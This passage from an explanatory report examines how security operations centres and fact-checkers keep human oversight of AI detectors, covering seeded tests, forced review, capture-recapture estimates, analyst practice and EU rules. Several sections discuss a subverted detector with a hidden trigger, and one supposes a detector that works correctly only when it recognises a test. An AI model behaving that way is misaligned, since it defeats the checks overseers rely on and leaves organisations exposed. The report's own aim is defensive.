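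Explanations can also add to people's work. According to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, Raghvendra Singh interviewed 32 security professionals and found that AI left them with fewer alerts but more reasoning to evaluate for each one. Singh calls this "explanation load".

Software could do some of that checking. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had AI models look for security flaws in code using notes from another program. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false notes that a check was missing did little harm. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Adding a separate step to check each note against the code raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring, though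 a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. An email system could similarly check each claim behind a "harmless" verdict before an analyst sees the verdict.

### Confidence scores and the cost of errors

An AI's confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Among alerts that a calibrated detector gives a 9% chance of being an attack, about 9% are attacks. Even a calibrated score doesn't tell an analyst what to do, because that depends on the cost of each kind of error. Investigating is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above

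cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating an alert is a 1/11, or about 9%, chance of attack. An analyst who reads "85% likely to be harmless" might close the alert. A display that shows "15% risk of attack, investigate above 9%" gives the same probability but makes the right decision clear.

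*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) tested this threshold with two simple detectors on a public dataset of network attacks.

| Detector and rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 50% threshold | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated, 9% threshold | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest, 50% threshold | 27,400 | 12,034 |
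| Random forest, calibrated, 9% threshold | 77 | 18,007 |

The new rule prevented three to five misses for every false alarm it added. But attacks are much more common in this dataset than in a real alert stream, where the rule would add far more false alarms for each miss it prevented.

The study also had no human participants. Its simulated analysts followed the threshold exactly, so the results show the value of a better threshold, not of a better display. Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that sends an alert to an analyst if its probability is between 45% and 55%, even if that is below the threshold. With a 9% threshold, the rule has no effect because those alerts already go to an analyst. They plan a trial with 40 people.

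Results from human participants are less encouraging. Kokje and colleagues found that showing a similarity score for each pair of faces alongside the AI's verdict did not improve accuracy, whether people always saw the score or had to ask for it. Participants may have needed to know what made the faces similar, which a single number doesn't show.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

A detector's confidence can also determine which items a person sees. Suppose a missed attack costs as much as 100 analyst reviews, and wrongly blocking a harmless email costs as much as five. If the probability of an attack is p, the expected cost is 100p reviews for closing the alert and 5(1 − p) reviews for blocking the email.

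Passing the email to an analyst costs one review plus the analyst's own errors. If analysts miss 17% of attacks and wrongly block 35% of harmless emails, as Bono's analysts would have without AI, the expected cost is

1 + 0.17 × 100p + 0.35 × 5(1 − p)

Closing is the best choice when p is below about 3%, and blocking is the best choice when it is above 11%. Only the emails in between are worth an analyst's time. If the analyst never made a mistake, that range would be 1% to 80%. The more skilled the analysts are, the more cases the AI should pass to them. If their skills fade, the same rule will give them fewer cases and less practice.

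The example assumes that analysts are equally accurate on all emails, but the most useful cases to pass to them are those where they have information the AI lacks. Ndichu and colleagues' list of alert triage methods includes "learning to defer", which trains a system to choose which cases to pass on.

At the university SOC, for example, the assistant was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those involved the same kind of internet tunnel, which would look suspicious in many companies but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. Banstola and colleagues describe the problem as missing background knowledge rather than bad reasoning.

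This design can't catch mistakes that the detector makes with high confidence. An attacker who has practiced against the detector will try to cause those mistakes. Canale's small models gave nearly the same confidence for every answer, and models like that would pass on almost everything or almost nothing.

### Autonomy set by the stakes

An organisation can give a detector more freedom for some actions than for others. It can let the AI search logs without asking, let it quarantine a suspicious email if someone can easily release the email, and require it to ask a person before disconnecting a server. The right amount of freedom depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, whether anyone can undo it, and how much harm would come from waiting.

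Banstola and colleagues gave their assistant the lowest level of autonomy. It could search the SOC's systems but not change them, so a mistake could lead to a wasted investigation but could not cut off anyone's access. Even with read-only access, the assistant could still mislead an analyst into dismissing a real attack.

Closing an alert about a real attack can do more damage than blocking an account for an hour, and a mistaken block is easier to notice because the user will complain. So an organisation that requires approval for drastic actions, such as blocking accounts, but lets the AI close alerts on its own may leave the more harmful mistakes unchecked. The possible damage from closing an alert depends on what an intruder could reach. Alongside fixed rules like Canale's, a company might therefore let the AI close alerts about ordinary laptops but require a person to review those involving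 administrators' accounts or payment systems.

Attackers can exploit this arrangement by starting with an ordinary laptop and working towards the payment system. The company could limit this by raising the level of review when several minor alerts involve connected people or devices.

There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work in practice. Ndichu and colleagues classify triage systems as automation, augmentation or collaboration, according to how AI and people share the work. Of the 87 main studies in their review, only a small subset tested a system in a working security operations center (SOC).

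### Assistants that help readers check the news

The same choices arise when a reader asks a chatbot about the burst-dam headline. The chatbot could ask the reader when the photograph first appeared, or show the earliest copy it can find next to a statement from the dam's operator, instead of answering "false". The reader could then see that the photograph is years old.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for this kind of tool in general. It objects that most explanations, even those in cognitive forcing designs, still justify the machine's recommendation. It proposes software that helps people test their own hypotheses by giving evidence for and against each one.

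Showing sources probably helps most readers more than asking them questions. Finding the original photograph may take a reader half an hour, while comparing two pictures takes seconds, so showing sources meets Vasconcelos and colleagues' condition for a helpful explanation. Questions leave that search to the reader. They may teach more, which the correlation in Rani and colleagues' chatbot study weakly supports, but a reader in a hurry can ignore them.

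When an assistant gives no verdict, readers also lose the benefit of correct ones. In experiments by He and colleagues, GPT-5.1's correct verdicts made people's trust in headlines more accurate. Readers who wouldn't open a source might end up worse informed without a verdict. Sources alone also wouldn't protect readers on topics where the assistant finds mostly propaganda.

A compromise would be to show the sources first and the verdict on request. Buçinca and colleagues tested advice on request, though for meals instead of news, and their results suggest that it would reduce over-reliance but not remove it. In Kokje and colleagues' study, however, participants asked for the AI's advice on 27% of the face pairs and followed it more readily than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

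### Friction, authority and what analysts want

Designs that make people think can be unpopular. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people were best at resisting wrong advice when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding thinking got most of the benefit. A security analyst who has to record a judgement 200 times a day may start clicking "harmless" without reading, and the record would look like independent review when it wasn't. Using these designs only for high-stakes alerts would reduce this risk, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving them for the few cases where they are likely to change the decision.

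No design helps if people lack the time or authority to disagree. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, software that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with its ratings 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This suggests that officials don't review the high-risk ratings carefully, though it doesn't prove that they approve ratings without review, because most ratings may be correct "low risk" ones.

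Rules meant to ensure accountability can also discourage analysts from disagreeing with the AI. The organisations in Singh's interviews handle disagreements between people and AI with second opinions, dual approvals and written justifications for overriding the AI. If analysts have to write a justification only when they disagree, agreeing is always less work. Asking for a short reason in a random share of cases, whatever the analyst decided, would remove this incentive to agree.

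Analysts may not want to share decisions with AI. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of responding to attacks. They favoured work done entirely by people or entirely by machines, and had little desire for anything in between. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually.

This is a serious objection to designs that put a person and an AI on every alert, but the preferences people state in a survey may not predict how they use a tool that suits their work. Analysts could choose to use the university's assistant or do the whole investigation themselves. Once the assistant provided screenshots, three of them submitted most of the 108 alerts to it.

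The surveyed analysts' preference for a single decision-maker on each email also fits one of the better-supported designs. A SOC could let the AI handle most reported emails alone and have analysts judge the rest from start to finish without seeing the AI's verdict, so that their judgements stay independent of it.

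## Designs that keep skills alive and test the detector

However an organisation divides up its alerts, it cannot tell from any single decision whether the detector has begun to miss attacks, or whether analysts could still find them unaided. To find out, it needs measures that work across many decisions. It can plant fake attacks, recheck items the detector cleared, have people search for attacks independently, or have them practise without AI.

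### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have long tested their security staff with threat image projection. Software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. Fake threats usually appear in 1% to 4% of bags. People tend to overlook threats they rarely see, so showing them fake ones should help.

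In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these seeded tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fake images. Seeded tests are therefore better for comparing screeners or tracking them over time than for estimating how many real threats they catch.

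Some fake threats are easy to find because they look unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 600 of the images on 83 screeners. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other items, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. If the same holds at other airports, unrealistic images explain only a small part of the gap between seeded and covert tests.

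Neither study compared screeners who took seeded tests with screeners who didn't, so neither shows that the tests improve detection. Average scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but either better training or familiarity with the same fakes could explain the rise. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images once screeners find about 90% of them.

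Buser and colleagues also warn against relying on projected images alone. Screeners who only see fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once the software tells them it contains no fake. An email system could have the same effect if it instantly told analysts "this was not a test", so it should tell them only after they have finished investigating.

### Planting attacks for an AI detector

The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automatic explosive detection, so the tests measured only human performance. To test an AI detector, an organisation has to plant fake attacks among the items the detector examines. It can also test its analysts by planting some among the cleared items they recheck.

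If a company plants 50 fake attacks and the detector catches 45, the detector's recall on attacks like these is probably between 78% and 97% (a 95% confidence interval). If it caught 450 of 500, the range would narrow to 87–92%.

A small seeded test can reveal a large drop in a detector's recall. In the earlier example, where recall had fallen from 90% to 50%, analysts needed about 90,000 random reviews to tell the difference with a 5% risk of error in each direction. Thirteen planted attacks would be enough, because a detector with 90% recall catches at least ten of the 13 about 97% of the time, while one with 50% recall does so less than 5% of the time.

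The result applies only to the kinds of attack the company planted. In Canale's simulation, a company that planted only familiar types would have measured 88% recall without learning how few unfamiliar attacks its software caught. Old test attacks also lose their value, because a vendor may train the detector on them, much as screeners get used to the same images.

A subverted detector can easily pass a seeded test, because it fails only on the inputs the attacker chose. If the attacker had made it approve every email that imitated one particular supplier, a company with 200 suppliers could find the flaw by planting one imitation of each. But the trigger could instead be a rare phrase or an unusual file name, and nobody can plant an example of every possible trigger. A detector that could distinguish tests from normal use could also work correctly only during tests.

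Planting fake attacks in people's queues can lead them to raise more false alarms, a drawback that planting them for software doesn't have. Suppose readers see 100 real attacks among 10,000 emails, with the same sensitivity (d′ = 2) and the same weights for misses and false alarms as in the earlier threshold calculations. At the best threshold for that rate, they miss 56 of the attacks. Adding about 420 fake attacks would raise the prevalence to 5%. If readers adjusted to the new rate, they would miss only 25 of the real attacks but raise about 770 more false alarms, or 25 for each extra real attack caught.

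In the example, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so this is a poor trade-off while the filter works. It makes more sense as a precaution against the filter failing, or where people have become too reluctant to report.

### Phishing simulations

Employers already test people with simulated phishing emails. They usually set the email filter to let these through, so the tests don't measure how well the filter works. Sending similar emails without that exemption would test the filter too.

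Scores from simulations are hard to compare over time. Click rates in Ho and colleagues' trial depended heavily on the email, so a fall in clicks from one month to the next may only mean that the later email was easier to spot. Buser and colleagues found that each X-ray screener needed about 100 tests before random differences in difficulty evened out enough for a rough comparison between screeners. They recommend more if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training. An employee who received one simulated email a month would take over eight years to receive 100. If phishing tests vary in difficulty as much as X-ray tests do, an employer can use them to track a whole department but shouldn't use them to judge individuals.

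A phishing simulation is more useful if the employer counts reports as well as clicks. The employer can then follow each reported email to the security operations centre (SOC) and see whether the AI triage agent closes it as harmless. This tests both the employees and the agent, as long as the software doesn't recognise the simulation and set it aside.

### Forced review of closed items

An organisation can avoid guessing what attacks look like by having people recheck items it actually received. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for a security operations centre on a submarine. A sailor who operates the combat systems would also watch a security display covering nearly a thousand devices. Software would estimate how busy the sailor was from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number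 of nearby vessels. The AI would handle more alerts alone when the sailor was busier.

Conklin and colleagues recognise that the sailor could learn from this to approve whatever the AI decides. They therefore require the system to record every alert the AI handles and periodically force the sailor to review a sample, though they don't specify how large the sample should be. They expect these reviews to keep the sailor's trust in line with the AI's real performance. Nobody has tested the design, and Conklin and colleagues call its central claim "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

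They also hope that forced review will make the AI's reliability look variable, because people monitor automation more closely when its reliability varies. This is doubtful if the AI rarely makes mistakes. If only one closed item in 10,000 is an attack, a sailor who reviews 20 a day will find one every year or two, and on all the other days will see that the AI was right. Planting a few fake attacks in the sample would give the sailor something to find.

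Three details would make forced review more informative:

- The system should choose items at random. Conklin and colleagues write only of "periodic" sampling, and an attacker who knew the schedule could avoid it.
- Reviewers shouldn't see the AI's verdict. Bono's analysts overlooked far more of the planted misses when they saw it.
- The sample should include items from busy periods, when an attacker may prefer to strike. Because the system keeps the records, people can review these items later.

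The company can recheck risky items more often and still estimate the total number of misses. If it reviews 10% of closed alerts about administrators' accounts and 1% of all others, it should count each miss it finds on an administrator's account as ten and each miss elsewhere as 100.

Random review can expose a subverted detector, because nobody has to guess the attacker's trigger. Take the earlier example of 20 emails that a tampered detector always clears, and suppose the company rechecks a random 5% of cleared emails. If reviewers recognise 83% of the attacks they see, as Bono's analysts did without AI, the chance that they find at least one is

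1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.83)^20 ≈ 57%

Against a single email, the chance is only about 4%.

### Searching independently

People can also look for attacks without starting from the AI's output, as Tier 3 analysts do when they search for attacks that raised no alert. Comparing the attacks they find with those the AI finds gives an estimate of how many both missed.

This is capture-recapture, the method used in the earlier estimate for two AIs. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking one catch and checking what share of a later catch is marked.

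Suppose the AI finds 40 attacks in a month. People search the same records independently and find 20, of which the AI had also found ten. The AI therefore caught half of the attacks that people found. If those 20 are typical, its recall is 50%, and the estimated total is

40 × 20 / 10 = 80

| | AI found | AI missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| People missed | 30 | 30 (estimated) | 60 |
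| Total | 40 | 40 | 80 |

People found only a quarter of the attacks, but their search showed that the AI was missing half. This estimate is rough, because ten out of 20 is compatible with a recall from 27% to 73%. The total number of attacks could therefore be between about 55 and about 147.

As with two AIs, the estimate is too optimistic if people and the AI tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose there were another 40 attacks on a server that kept no logs, so neither people nor the AI could have found them. The real total would be 120 and the AI's recall 33%, but the company's counts would be the same. The same error occurs, in a less extreme form, whenever some attacks are harder than others for both people and the AI to find.

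The company can also underestimate the AI's recall if people search mainly where they suspect the AI is weak, because few of the attacks they find will be ones the AI also found. Such searches are useful for finding attacks but not for measuring recall, so the company should keep them separate from the searches it uses to measure recall.

Capture-recapture works best where attacks are common, as among the emails that employees report. Serious intrusions are too rare for a precise estimate. If people found two in a year and the AI had caught both, its recall could still be anything from 16% to 100%. The method could also help a social media platform estimate how much misinformation its software misses, but only if fact-checkers found the false posts without the software's suggestions.

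An independent search can expose a subverted detector as well as a mistaken one, since an attacker who fools the AI hasn't necessarily fooled people using other evidence. The search fails if the detector also controls which records the organisation keeps, because the searchers would never see what it had discarded.

### Practice without AI

These checks all depend on people who can recognise an attack without help. Aviation research offers some evidence about which skills people lose when they rely on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually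 handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

The pilots who did worse at these mental tasks also tended to let their minds wander more when the automation was on. The study didn't follow pilots over time, so it can't show that automation caused the problems. If detection skills fade in the same way, analysts may still recognise a forged address when shown one but struggle to decide which logs to open next. Practice should therefore include whole investigations as well as quizzes about suspicious emails.

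Practice can also become too predictable. In an earlier simulator study by Casner and colleagues, 18 airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they had been in training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Similarly, an analyst who knows that an exercise contains an attack gets little practice at noticing one.

A SOC could give its analysts practice by scheduling manual shifts, in which they work through live alerts without seeing the AI's verdicts. The AI could keep running in the background so that any threats it would have caught don't get through. Comparing its results with the analysts' afterwards would also provide data for capture-recapture, which estimates how many threats both missed, with little extra work.

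An exercise with the detector switched off trains a different skill, deciding which alerts to skip when there are far too many to investigate. Analysts could practice this on a copy of old data, since switching off a live detector would expose the company to real attacks.

Junior analysts need feedback most. They could investigate old cases with known outcomes, write down a verdict, and only then see the AI's answer and the correct one. This would take up supervisors' time, but it would probably teach juniors more about attacks than triaging live alerts, which gives them little feedback.

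Practice exposes a mistaken or subverted detector only if someone compares people's results with the detector's, but it also makes the other measures work better. If the reviewers in the earlier example recognised 54% of attacks instead of 83%, their chance of finding at least one of the tampered detector's 20 emails would fall from 57% to 42%.

### The cost in staff time

A hypothetical company has five analysts, and its employees report 1,000 emails a week. Its AI has 80% precision and recall and clears 880 of them. At Bono's 1.8 minutes per harmless email, this saves about 26 hours of work a week. The table is based on 15 minutes to prepare each planted attack and ten minutes to resolve each false alarm.

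| Measure | Hours a week | Mistaken detector | Subverted detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting 50 fake attacks a month | 2.9 | Can expose it, for the kinds planted | Can expose it only if someone guesses the trigger |
| Rechecking 44 cleared emails a week without the AI's verdict | 3.8 | Can expose it | Can expose it if the sample includes an affected email |
| Independent search, two days a month | 3.7 | Can expose it | Can expose it |
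| Half a day of practice a month for each analyst | 4.6 | Can't expose it alone | Can't expose it alone |

All four together would take 15 hours a week, which is 7.5% of the analysts' time but more than half of the time the AI saves on emails. A company this size might reasonably start with planted attacks and forced review, which would use about a quarter of the time saved. It might also run manual shifts that also serve as independent searches.

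A company with ten times as many emails would save 264 hours a week, and the same programme would take up less than 6% of that while measuring the detector's recall just as precisely. But 44 emails would be only 0.5% of those cleared, and the chance of catching the attacker's 20 emails would drop from 57% to about 8%. To keep the same protection against a subverted detector, the company would have to increase the sample as its email traffic grew.

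### What official guidance and law require

The most detailed official advice on keeping manual skills is for operational technology, the systems that control physical processes such as power generation and water treatment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in five other countries. It mostly covers AI that helps run industrial equipment, but it mentions threat detection as one use.

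The guidance warns that operators who rely on AI may miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It advises organisations to:

- train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses
- maintain their operational skills alongside the AI
- have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
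- set thresholds for switching back to systems without AI, for instance when the AI's performance drops too low

The guidance is voluntary. It recommends regular attacks by friendly testers and advises operators to understand how often the AI produces false positives and false negatives, but it doesn't ask for regular manual drills or specify how often staff should practise. An organisation that doesn't track recall won't know when its detector has fallen below the performance threshold, so it would need seeded tests or one of the other checks before it could use the threshold.

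The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, spot malfunctions, override their output and stop them safely. Providers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. But awareness of a bias doesn't give anyone the skill to notice a missed attack, and Article 14 doesn't require practice without AI or seeded tests. EU aviation rules are stricter and require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold on projected images, as Buser and colleagues note.

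Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

Most detectors that organisations use against cyberattacks will probably remain outside these rules even then. The Act treats AI safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count. For example, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* excludes AI that watches an electricity grid's networks for intruders from the high-risk category, but includes AI that looks for anomalies in the grid's operation to support shutdown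 decisions. A missed intruder could also cause a blackout, so the distinction depends more on what the provider intends the system to do than on the harm its failure could cause.

Some AI security components in wireless devices may be exceptions. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission treated them as high-risk. That may no longer hold, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems intended to protect people's health and safety or property.

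Detectors of fake images can count as high-risk under the Act when the police use them. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced by Springlex (2024), includes AI that helps police evaluate the reliability of evidence. Examples from the European Commission suggest that this covers tools that check whether a photograph or recording is a deepfake. The same software would probably not count as high-risk if a newspaper used it to check a reader's photograph.

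A chatbot that checks headlines would also usually be outside the rules. The nearest category, described in EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, covers AI intended to influence elections or how people vote, which a fact-checking tool isn't normally meant to do. The Commission has published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but its interpretation could still change.

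One broader duty in the Act does apply to ordinary SOCs. The Act used to require every organisation that used AI to ensure that its staff knew enough about AI. Since the 2026 amendment, it only requires them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. An employer could meet that duty with a course on how language models work, without ever checking whether its analysts can find an attack that the AI has missed.
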